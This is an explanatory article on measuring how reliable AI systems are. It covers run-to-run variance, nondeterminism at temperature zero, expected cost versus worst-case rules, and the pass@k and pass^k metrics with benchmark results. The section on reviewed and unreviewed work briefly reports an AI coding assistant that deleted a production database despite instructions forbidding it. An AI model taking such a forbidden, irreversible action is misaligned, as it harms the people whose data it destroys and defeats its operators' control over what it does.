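# Measuring the reliability of AI systems in high-stakes work: repeated trials, worst cases and variance

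## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

Reliability is the degree to which a system does what people need every time they use it, not only on average. One international standard defines it as performing as required, "without failure", over a stated period and in stated conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which cites this definition, argues that tests of AI systems measure almost only accuracy, meaning how often a system gets things right.

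Most of the AI systems at issue run on large language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece. Some only answer questions, while others are agents, in which software lets the model use tools to search the web, run code or issue a refund. Either kind may succeed at a task once and fail when given exactly the same task again.

A *task* is one piece of work whose result someone can score, such as a medical question or a software bug. A *run* is one attempt by a system at one task. The *success probability*, p, is the chance that a system succeeds at a given task in a single run. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they have to estimate it from repeated runs. Seven successes in ten runs suggest a p near 0.7, but a system with a p of 0.5 will succeed seven or more times in ten about one time in six.

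The *average score* is the mean result over all tasks and runs. Suppose a system drafts the same hospital discharge summary five times, and a grader (the person, program or model that scores the work) gives the drafts 90, 88, 91, 35 and 89 points out of 100. The average is 78.6, though no draft scored close to that. The *floor* is the lower end of a system's results, which is 35 here if it is defined as the lowest of five runs. Anyone reporting a floor needs to say how it was calculated, because the lowest of fifty runs will usually be below the lowest of five even if the system is the same.

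Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. *Within-task variance* is how much results differ between runs of the same task, as with the five drafts. *Between-task variance* is how much average results differ between tasks, because some are harder than others.

### Two systems that both score 60%

Two systems can both average 60% on the same 100 tasks but differ in consistency. A steady system solves the same 60 tasks every time and fails the other 40. An erratic system has a 0.6 probability of solving each of the 100 tasks on any given attempt.

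If we pick one task and one run at random, and count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the result for either system is 1 with probability 0.6, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Whenever results can only be 0 or 1, an average of m fixes the total variance at m(1 − m). If someone repeated the whole test, the erratic system's total would typically change by about five tasks either way, but a single total can't show this, so only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish the two systems.

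| | Steady system | Erratic system (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Total variance of single results | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Between-task variance | 0.24 | 0 |
| Within-task variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Tasks solved in both of two runs | 60 | 36 |
| Tasks failed in both of two runs | 40 | 16 |
| Tasks with one success and one failure | 0 | 48 |
| Tasks solved in all of five runs | 60 | about 8 |

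The variance rows follow from the law of total variance. In words: the total variance of single results equals the variance of the tasks' average results, plus the average of the variances within tasks. With Y for the result of one run, the formula is

Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | task)] + E[Var(Y | task)]

where E stands for the mean. For tasks with only success or failure, E(Y | task) is simply p, and the variance within a task is p(1 − p). That quantity is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Real systems fall somewhere between the two extremes. One with p = 0.9 on half the tasks and p = 0.3 on the other half also averages 60%, and its 0.24 splits into 0.09 between tasks and 0.15 within them.

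Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same formula to tests of language models and calls its two parts data variance and prediction variance. He notes that within-task variance is usually hard to measure in the physical world, because people can't completely forget what they thought the first time and doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again. With software, anyone who can pay for the extra runs can measure it. For someone who cares only about these 100 tasks, the differences between them add no uncertainty. They do add uncertainty when the 100 stand in for a larger population of tasks, since another 100 might have been easier.

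The Princeton University researchers favour failures that fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, because people can then work around them. But if nobody can recognise the 40 bad tasks in advance, the steady system's failures are just as surprising the first time as the erratic system's. The erratic system has an advantage where answers are easy to check, since a user can keep running it until it produces a good one. That advantage disappears where checking is difficult or the action is irreversible.

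### Same conditions, changed conditions

So far, all runs of a task have taken place under the same conditions. For a *repeatability condition of measurement*, the international vocabulary of measurement science from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time. *Repeatability* is agreement between results under such conditions. *Reproducibility* is agreement between results when stated conditions change, such as the operator or the location. The JCGM adds that a specification should give both the changed and the unchanged conditions as far as is practical.

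Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, applied the terms repeatability and reproducibility to language models, working from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. To measure repeatability, they kept the model, prompt, settings and patient case the same. To measure reproducibility, they changed only the prompt, using five versions that each asked for a different style of diagnostic reasoning. Another team could vary the user or the hospital instead, so a reproducibility figure means little unless readers know what varied.

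Even when a customer sends a model the same prompt twice over the internet, the conditions may not be identical, because the customer cannot recreate the state of the company's servers. Measured repeatability therefore includes some variation that a metrologist would attribute to changed conditions.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually at random, in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most probable token. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before converting it, so lowering the temperature widens the gaps between scores and raising it narrows them.

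*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a simplified customer-service agent facing a refund request. The agent has four possible next steps, each treated as a single token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The probability of looking up the order rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and drops to 45% at temperature 2. By these figures, two runs would take different first steps about 53% of the time at temperature 1 and almost a quarter of the time at temperature 0.5.

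Differences then compound, because the model computes each new token from text that includes the tokens it has already chosen. In a chatbot this may only change the phrasing, but in an agent, a few different tokens in a database query can add pending accounts to a list of active ones, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on that list.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because by convention the decoder then always takes the highest-scoring token. The output often still varies between runs, partly because of rounding.

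Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If the two 4s are added first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. A token's score comes from very long sums of this kind, which graphics processors split into pieces and add in parallel.

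Sources disagree about why the order of addition changes from one run to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this because repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives results identical to the last bit, even with parallel threads. It attributes the change to server load instead. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same mechanism. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit this explanation well, since they varied batch size as well as the type and number of processors.

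These rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where other tokens also have a real chance of being chosen. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, while in another run "know" led by almost six percentage points. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too.

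Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the model's arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that had previously taken 26.

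Queens is in New York City, so that split did no harm, but Yuan and colleagues found that rounding can turn right answers into wrong ones. They ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. The largest variation came from a reasoning model on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about nine percentage points across the twelve set-ups, or roughly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. When the team switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, the variation disappeared on the competition problems and nearly disappeared on the larger set.

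An agent's results can vary between runs even when its arithmetic is exactly reproducible. Hydari and Iqbal point out that using the same random numbers in every run does not stop a web page or database from changing, or a tool from timing out. Tests also add variation. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer, and its replies differ between runs too. Some of the spread in the agent's results therefore comes from the simulated customer, though real customers also vary in what they say. Graders can also give identical work different scores.

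In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study behind the Princeton comment, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero where they could, but outcomes still varied between runs. They kept the providers' default settings for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because users can't set the temperature of those models.

### Accuracy, rewording, confidence and attack

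*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. An AI system that recommends the same wrong dose on every run is likewise repeatable but wrong. Shyr and colleagues found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility. However, their repeatability and reproducibility scores compare the meaning of whole responses and the spread of token probabilities, not whether the diagnosis was right each time. High average accuracy also limits how much a system's results can vary. Within-task variance can't exceed m(1 − m), where m is the average accuracy, so a system that averages 99% has a variance of at most 0.0099. Even that may be too much if the remaining 1% does serious damage.

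Robustness to rewording is a separate property. A system might respond to "cancel my subscription" one way every time and to "end my plan" a different way every time. Repeating either request alone would not reveal the problem. In measurement terms, this is a failure of reproducibility, where the changed condition is the wording.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The erratic system could attach "60% confident" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its users couldn't tell which answers to trust. For that, the system would have to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures, an ability Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. They also use "reliability" as an umbrella term that includes robustness, predictability and the severity of errors,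 and they call agreement between repeated runs "consistency".

Resistance to deliberate attacks is a separate question from reliability in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks and study only natural variation and accidental faults. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, likewise treats adversarial "red-team" testing as a separate kind of evaluation. A success probability describes how a system performs on the inputs it gets in ordinary use. But an attacker can keep searching for an input that makes the system fail, so a system that fails once in a million ordinary runs may fail every time for someone who has found such an input.

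## When does the worst result matter more than the average?

An average score treats every failure alike, so it can put two systems in the wrong order when some failures do far more damage than others. Suppose system A succeeds on 95% of cases. Another 4.5% end in minor failures, each with a cost of 1, and 0.5% end in severe failures, each with a cost of 500. System B succeeds on only 90% of cases, but all its failures are minor. To get a system's expected cost, multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results:

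A: 0.045 × 1 + 0.005 × 500 = 2.545

B: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

B is the better system even though A is more accurate, because A's expected harm is about 25 times as high. B remains better as long as a severe failure is more than 11 times as bad as a minor one. If a severe failure is 500 times as bad, A is the better choice only if it fails severely in fewer than about one case in 10,000.

### The case against a separate floor

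That calculation still takes an average, of harm instead of success, and a decision-maker who knows how much harm each outcome would do doesn't need to look at the worst result separately. Professional risk analysts already work this way. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that "risk" in their field often means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is.

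Expected utility theory is the general version, in which a rational person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the axioms behind it. The most important one here is independence, which requires that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion doesn't change the preference. Someone who accepts the axioms can't consistently add an extra penalty for bad results, because the utility assigned to each result already reflects how bad it is.

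A measure of the worst results can also give the same information as the average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result in a stated worst fraction of runs. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove that when imperfect results are rarer than the chosen fraction, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. The worst 20% of cases have an average cost of 12.725 for A and 0.5 for B, each five times the expected cost over all cases.

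A safety score meant to reveal rare, severe failures can still be an average. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. But they calculate the safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from one, so that agent would still score 0.99.

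So the objection holds for anyone who knows how likely and how harmful each kind of failure is and cares only about total expected harm. Few people choosing an AI system know that much, and not everyone thinks only total expected harm matters.

### When the costs are unknown

Most benchmarks record only whether a system succeeded. A hospital comparing systems A and B would see scores of 95 and 90, with no sign that some of A's failures are severe. Anyone trying to minimise expected harm needs to know what the failures were, and one way to find out is to examine the worst results. On this argument, the worst results matter only because they help in estimating expected harm.

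Some researchers weight failures by severity, but they have to choose the weights. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. They picked the lowest weights at which small changes to them no longer reordered the models much. That is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Rabanser and colleagues use weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, a ratio of 1:2:4. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, also uses 1:2:4, but to give more credit for correctly classifying more urgent patients.

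These scales disagree about A and B.

| Cost of a severe failure (minor = 1) | Expected cost of A | Expected cost of B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.10 | A |
| 24 | 0.165 | 0.10 | B |
| 500 | 2.545 | 0.10 | B |

Expected-cost reasoning can still work when a cost is uncertain. If a severe failure costs either 4 or 996 with equal probability, its mean cost is 500, so the answer is the same as before. The problem is harder when people can't assign a probability to an outcome at all.

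The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Both do fit the rule of calculating each option's expected utility under every set of probabilities the evidence allows, then choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

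Suppose the evidence shows only that system A fails severely in between 0 and 1.5 of every 10,000 cases, while its success rate stays at 95%. Its expected cost then lies between 0.05 and about 0.125. Someone who uses the midpoint, 0.087, chooses A over B, while someone who guards against the least favourable probability chooses B. The second choice requires an aversion to unknown probabilities, which is not part of ordinary expected-cost reasoning.

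Identifying and avoiding the worst outcomes also takes less information than calculating expected utilities, as *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. A pharmacist can recognise a fatal dose without knowing how many delayed prescriptions would be equally bad. If good estimates of harm are hard or impossible to get, a floor on the worst result may be a reasonable substitute, even for someone whose aim is to minimise expected harm.

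### Who bears the harm

Expected cost adds up harm across people. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* calls this approach "strictly impersonal", since a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. Many people find that hard to accept for serious injuries, because a patient injured by an AI system does not benefit from the next patient's better care. Whether one patient's benefit can justify another's serious injury is a moral question that data on costs cannot settle.

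It doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because B has the lower expected cost for every patient, but it matters when the system with the lower expected cost also has the worse failures. Suppose system C fails severely in 0.1% of cases and has no other failures, while system D has minor failures in 60% of cases and no severe ones. With the same costs as before, C's expected cost is 0.5 and D's is 0.6.

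Contractualists, who hold that moral rules must be justifiable to each person, disagree about choices like this one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Some ask whether anyone could reasonably object before the outcome is known. A patient might well accept C on those terms, just as people cycle to the shops to save half an hour despite a slightly higher risk of a fatal accident. Others look at what actually happened to each person. By that standard, the severely injured patient has a much stronger complaint against C than any patient has against D.

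Patients could also object to C in advance if its severe failures all fell on people with one rare condition. This counts against preferring consistent failures, since a system that always fails on the same tasks may always fail the same people. Expected utility also does not account for how risk is distributed among people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of risk, it requires exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death rather than a hundred people to a probability of 0.01 each, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

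Someone could also choose D without any view about fairness, simply from risk aversion. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* gives this a precise form. For a gamble with two possible outcomes,

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements above the worst outcome count for less. With costs as negative values, C then comes to −500 + 0.999² × 500, or about −1.00, and D comes to −1 + 0.4² × 1 = −0.84. D wins. Critics object that rules of this kind violate independence, and that people who follow them may make inconsistent plans over time or turn down free information.

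Risk aversion matters less for a large total than for a single case. A hospital that used C on 100,000 patients would expect about 100 severe failures, typically give or take 10, and a total cost near 50,000, compared with 60,000 for D. If failures are independent, C's total would be lower about 98% of the time. A cautious administrator who looks only at the total therefore has little reason to choose D, but a cautious patient treated once may have a good reason to. Philosophers disagree about whose caution should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak would use the affected person's attitude to risk, while Luc Bovens thinks someone deciding for another person can reasonably be more cautious than that person.

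### One fault at many sites

Failures may not be independent, because many hospitals can buy the same model. If 200 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that injures one patient, the expected number of injuries is two, and more than six is very unlikely. If all 200 use the same system, with the same 1% chance of a fault, the expected number is still two, but there is a 99% chance of no injuries and a 1% chance of 200, one at each hospital.

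If injuries simply add up, comparing expected harm can't distinguish these situations, and it doesn't permit extra weight on avoiding large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death against a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so someone who values deaths equally and additively must choose the risk of fifty. Someone who prefers 200 separate systems only because each disaster would be smaller must therefore be risk-averse about total harm.

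But injuries may not simply add up. Two hundred in one week could overwhelm the specialists who treat them, making each injury worse. An expected-cost calculation can include that effect, as well as the weakening of safeguards. If the same fire can destroy all three of a system's safety valves, the chance of total failure is higher than one in a billion, even if each valve fails only once in a thousand times. An AI checker built on the same model as the system it checks has a similar weakness. When Wu and colleagues had models review medical advice, the final answers scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average if a model reviewed a different model's work rather than its own. However, a single repair to a shared system can reach every site, which is an advantage over 200 separate systems.

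### What a worst-case rule gives up

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad, however unlikely that result is. Used alone, it is a poor way to choose an AI system. If one system fails severely once in a million cases and is otherwise perfect, and another fails in a minor way every time, maximin selects the second. Yet if a minor failure counts as 1 unit of harm and a severe one as 500, the second system's expected harm per case is 1 and the first's is 0.0005. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (2014), a critique of the philosopher John Rawls first printed in 1975, the economist John Harsanyi argued more generally that the principle leads to absurd decisions.

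Rawls defended maximin for a special case, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing how likely they are to end up in each position. Harsanyi assumed they knew the probabilities. Someone who has tested a system thousands of times is closer to the situation Harsanyi assumed for common failures, but closer to Rawls's for failures too rare to have appeared in the tests.

Rejecting an imperfect system also affects patients. In the main analysis by Wu and colleagues, all 24 systems gave some advice that could cause severe harm, at rates ranging from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, so a ban on any system capable of severe harm would exclude them all. Doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. That figure overstates what patients would lose under a ban, because doctors would still treat them without AI, and a fair comparison would use the care they would actually get.

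A limit on the probability of severe harm avoids the worst of these problems, and engineers use such limits as target failure rates. But it is still hard to justify choosing 0.1% over 0.2%, and small risks accumulate. If each of 1,000 patients faces an independent 0.1% risk, the chance that at least one is harmed is 63%.

### Reviewed and unreviewed work

The worst result also matters more when nobody reviews an output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the work first, from automation, where the output is the final action. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that tools whose output someone reviews get a reliability "discount".

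The size of the discount depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. Suppose someone checks every answer from system A, and a severe failure costs nothing once caught. If the reviewer catches a fraction d of severe failures, A's expected cost is

0.045 + 2.5 × (1 − d)

which falls below B's 0.10 only if d is above 97.8%. That is before counting the reviewer's time, which can be considerable in medicine.

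There are good reasons to doubt that clinicians would catch so many errors. Wu and colleagues cite time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. They warn that better systems can make this bias worse because people stop expecting errors. More than 80% of the severe errors in their test were omissions, and an incomplete answer can look complete. Reviewers can also remove good advice. In their randomised study, doctors did better with AI than without it, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had made.

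The same AI product can do both reviewed and unreviewed work. Rabanser and colleagues list coding assistants under augmentation, but they also cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A programmer may review every line of code an agent proposes and still let it run commands that take effect immediately. It makes more sense to consider each action separately, asking whether someone checks it first and whether anyone can undo it afterwards.

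### Will capable models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues say that measuring reliability separately is redundant only at perfect accuracy, because a system that is always right is also consistent. Current models are far from that on realistic agent tasks, they say, and harder benchmarks will keep them there. Short of perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can still differ as the steady and erratic systems do. In *New Paper* they say that 99% accuracy is not enough for autonomous work in high-stakes settings, which needs between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stops being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so they don't believe a straight-line projection of the current trend, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years.

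The appeal to harder benchmarks is the weakest part of this reply. A company that uses an agent to process refunds cares about the agent's accuracy on refunds, which may approach 100% however difficult the newest benchmark is.

The evidence on consistency also gives the objection some support. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports results for 15 agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It scores outcome consistency from 0 to 1, and an agent gets the highest score if, on each task, it either always succeeds or always fails. The four agents with accuracy above 74% were the most consistent, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87, while the other eleven scored between 0.55 and 0.80. Greater accuracy didn't always mean greater consistency, since the least accurate agent scored 0.80, largely by failing repeatedly.

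The objection fails because it ignores how severe the failures are. Three agents on the tracker had accuracy between 79% and 80%, yet they scored 0.47, 0.50 and 0.88 for how mild their rule violations were. Those scores rest on few violations, so the exact gaps may not mean much, but the following calculation doesn't depend on them. If each severe failure counts as a loss of 500, a system with 99.9% accuracy whose failures are all severe has an expected loss of 0.5, five times that of system B, which has 90% accuracy. It would need 99.98% accuracy just to match B. The accuracy a system needs therefore depends on the severity of its remaining failures.

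### When variety is useful

Some people want a system's results to vary. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and *New Paper* says the same of a creative writing assistant that always wrote the same story. An agent that tries different routes to a solution may also cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight or leave out measures that conflict with their purpose.

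That reply is a larger concession than necessary, because content can vary while quality stays consistent. If a tool offers a different set of good ideas on every run, each run is a success, so its outcome consistency is perfect. The objection applies mainly to measures of whether an agent takes the same steps or produces the same text each time.

Variation in quality can help if someone can throw away the bad results. Suppose one tool always produces ideas worth 5 out of 10, while another produces ideas worth 2 or 8 with equal probability. Both average 5. If a writer asks for five ideas and uses only the best, the steady tool still gives 5, but the erratic one gives about 7.8 on average.

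If users can leave out measures, a vendor could leave out the one on which its product does badly. Rabanser and colleagues chose their measures before running their experiments, and a buyer could ask vendors to do the same.

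## How are repeated success and worst answers turned into numbers?

The steady and erratic systems both score 60%, so evaluators need a measure that combines several runs of the same task to tell them apart. For work that either passes or fails, they mostly use two such measures, pass@k and pass^k.

If a system has success probability p on a task and its runs are independent, the chance that k runs all succeed is p^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the average of p^k over all tasks, and *pass@k* ("pass at k") is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is 1, both equal the average score.

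Researchers who test code generation use pass@k because a programmer with good automatic tests can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where tasks like refunds have to go right every time.

The steady system has a pass@8 and a pass^8 of 0.60, because it always solves the same 60 tasks and never the rest. The erratic system has a pass@8 above 0.999 and a pass^8 of 0.6⁸, or about 0.017.

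The sensible choice of k depends on how often people will rely on the system for the same kind of task. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks on which the system never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share on which it ever succeeds. On a task with p = 0.99, the chance of eight straight successes is 92%, but the chance of a hundred is only 37%.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

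Since nobody knows p, evaluators run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. They then ask what would happen if someone drew k of those n runs at random. The number of possible draws is C(n,k), pronounced "n choose k", which is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Of these, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. For one task, the estimates are therefore

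pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Suppose a system succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 35 of these sets contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or about 0.29. Drawing the runs one at a time gives the same result, 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8. One of the 120 sets contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120.

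Estimating p as 0.7 and cubing it gives 0.34, but estimates made this way are too high on average. For example, a system with p = 0.5 has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two runs, it succeeds zero times with probability 0.25, once with probability 0.5 and twice with probability 0.25. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0, 0.25 and 1 in those cases, for a weighted average of 0.375. The counting formula gives 0, 0 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.25, the true value. The formula works because any particular set of k runs has probability p^k of containing only successes, and an average over all sets of k runs has the same expected value.

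The counting formula gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) use the simpler estimate, (c/n)^k, because they argue that these zeros make it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. But at k = 20 the simpler estimate barely helps on difficult tasks, since 5 successes in 20 gives 0.25²⁰, which is effectively zero. It makes a difference mainly on tasks the system almost always solves, where 19 successes in 20 gives 0.36 instead of 0.

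The choice between the simpler estimate and the exact count can matter a good deal. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.6% for GPT-5.4, but the model solved only 128 of the 507 tasks (25.2%) in all 20 runs. For Claude Opus 5, the reported 47.5% equals the share of tasks it solved every time. The simpler estimate would give that figure only if none of the 160 tasks the model solved inconsistently had more than 15 successes in 20 runs, which is unlikely because those tasks averaged 12. The Opus 5 figure may therefore come from the exact count, so it's safer to compare models on exact counts alone.

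Both estimates assume that one run doesn't affect another. Li and colleagues restore the database before every attempt, since a refund issued in one run could otherwise prevent a refund in the next. They also count crashes and connection errors as failures. That is reasonable if customers would suffer from them too, but a single outage can then make many runs fail together, so those runs are no longer independent.

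### Why the average can't simply be raised to the power k

People who have only an average score sometimes estimate pass^k by raising that average to the power k. For k = 8, this gives 0.017 for both 60% systems. This estimate is right for the erratic system, which has the same p on every task, but for the steady system it is only about 1/36 of the true value.

The error comes from averaging too early. pass^k requires raising each task's p to the power k and then averaging, and the tasks with high p contribute nearly everything. The system from earlier with p = 0.9 on half its tasks and p = 0.3 on the other half also averages 0.6, but its pass^8 is

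(0.9⁸ + 0.3⁸) / 2 = (0.4305 + 0.0001) / 2 = 0.215

which is nearly 13 times the shortcut's answer. When k is 2, the size of the error has a simple form:

pass^2 = m² + between-task variance

where m is the average score. For the three systems this gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 and 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. The shortcut leaves out the variance term, so it works only if all tasks are equally difficult for the system. It can't overestimate pass^k. For pass@k the error goes the other way, because 1 − (1 − m)^k is too optimistic when tasks differ.

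The shortcut correctly gives the chance that eight different tasks, drawn at random from a large pool and each run once, will all succeed. That chance is m⁸ for both the steady system and the erratic one. However, pass^8 measures success across eight runs of the same task.

If each case arrives only once, the average score already gives the expected share of cases that go wrong. The pass^3 score becomes useful when the same kind of case keeps coming back, because it estimates how much of the workload a hospital could give an agent and expect three successes out of three. Evaluators sometimes blur this distinction when they explain why pass^k matters. For example, *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on 75 healthcare workflows, treats pass^3 as the figure that matters in practice because such workflows must succeed on every individual case. That is a good reason to reject pass@3, but not a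 reason to prefer pass^3 to the average score.

### τ-bench and later results

τ-bench, the test for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The simulated customer follows written instructions that the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The retail agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the records, and a policy document to follow. One of its rules is that a customer can exchange items from a delivered order only once.

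Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that the policy allows only one result. A run succeeds if the final database matches that result exactly and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the two amounts. Scoring is therefore fast and needs no grader's opinion. But an agent can pass after breaking a rule in a way that leaves no trace in the database, for example by issuing a return before the customer confirms it.

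Every run of a τ-bench task starts from the same database and instructions. The τ-bench team set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so pass^k measures partly whether the agent behaves the same way each time and partly whether it copes with changes in what the customer says.

The best agent tested used GPT-4o and averaged 61.2% on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. This was a sign of how unreliable agents were, as many people concluded. But if the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others. Working backwards from pass^8 to the average success rate is just as misleading, because the eighth root of 0.25 is 0.84, far above the agent's actual success rate.

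Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, later reported that the best models had scored above 80% on a single run in retail. It also reported that Anthropic had begun discussing pass^k in the documents it publishes about its models. Other researchers have since applied pass^k to newer agents and different tests. *GRADUS* (2026), a paper about training agents, gives results on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also take actions. *BizAgentBench* (2026) covers longer business tasks and counts a run as successful only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and leaves protected records alone.

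| Agent's model and test | Average score | pass^k | Average raised to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail (2024) | 61.2% | just under 25% (k = 8) | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, τ²-bench | 90% | 82% (k = 3) | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, τ²-bench | 86% | 76% (k = 3) | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol, BizAgentBench | 61.3% | 40.0% (k = 3) | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5, the 507 business tasks | 66.5% | 47.5% (k = 20) | 0.03% |
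| GPT-6 Astra, the 507 business tasks | 58.3% | 45.6% (k = 20) | 0.002% |

The rows for the 507 business tasks use exact counts of tasks solved in all 20 runs. Scores from different tests or with different k aren't comparable, so the table can't show whether agents have become more reliable since 2024. The shortcut's estimates in the table are all too low, and far too low when k is large.

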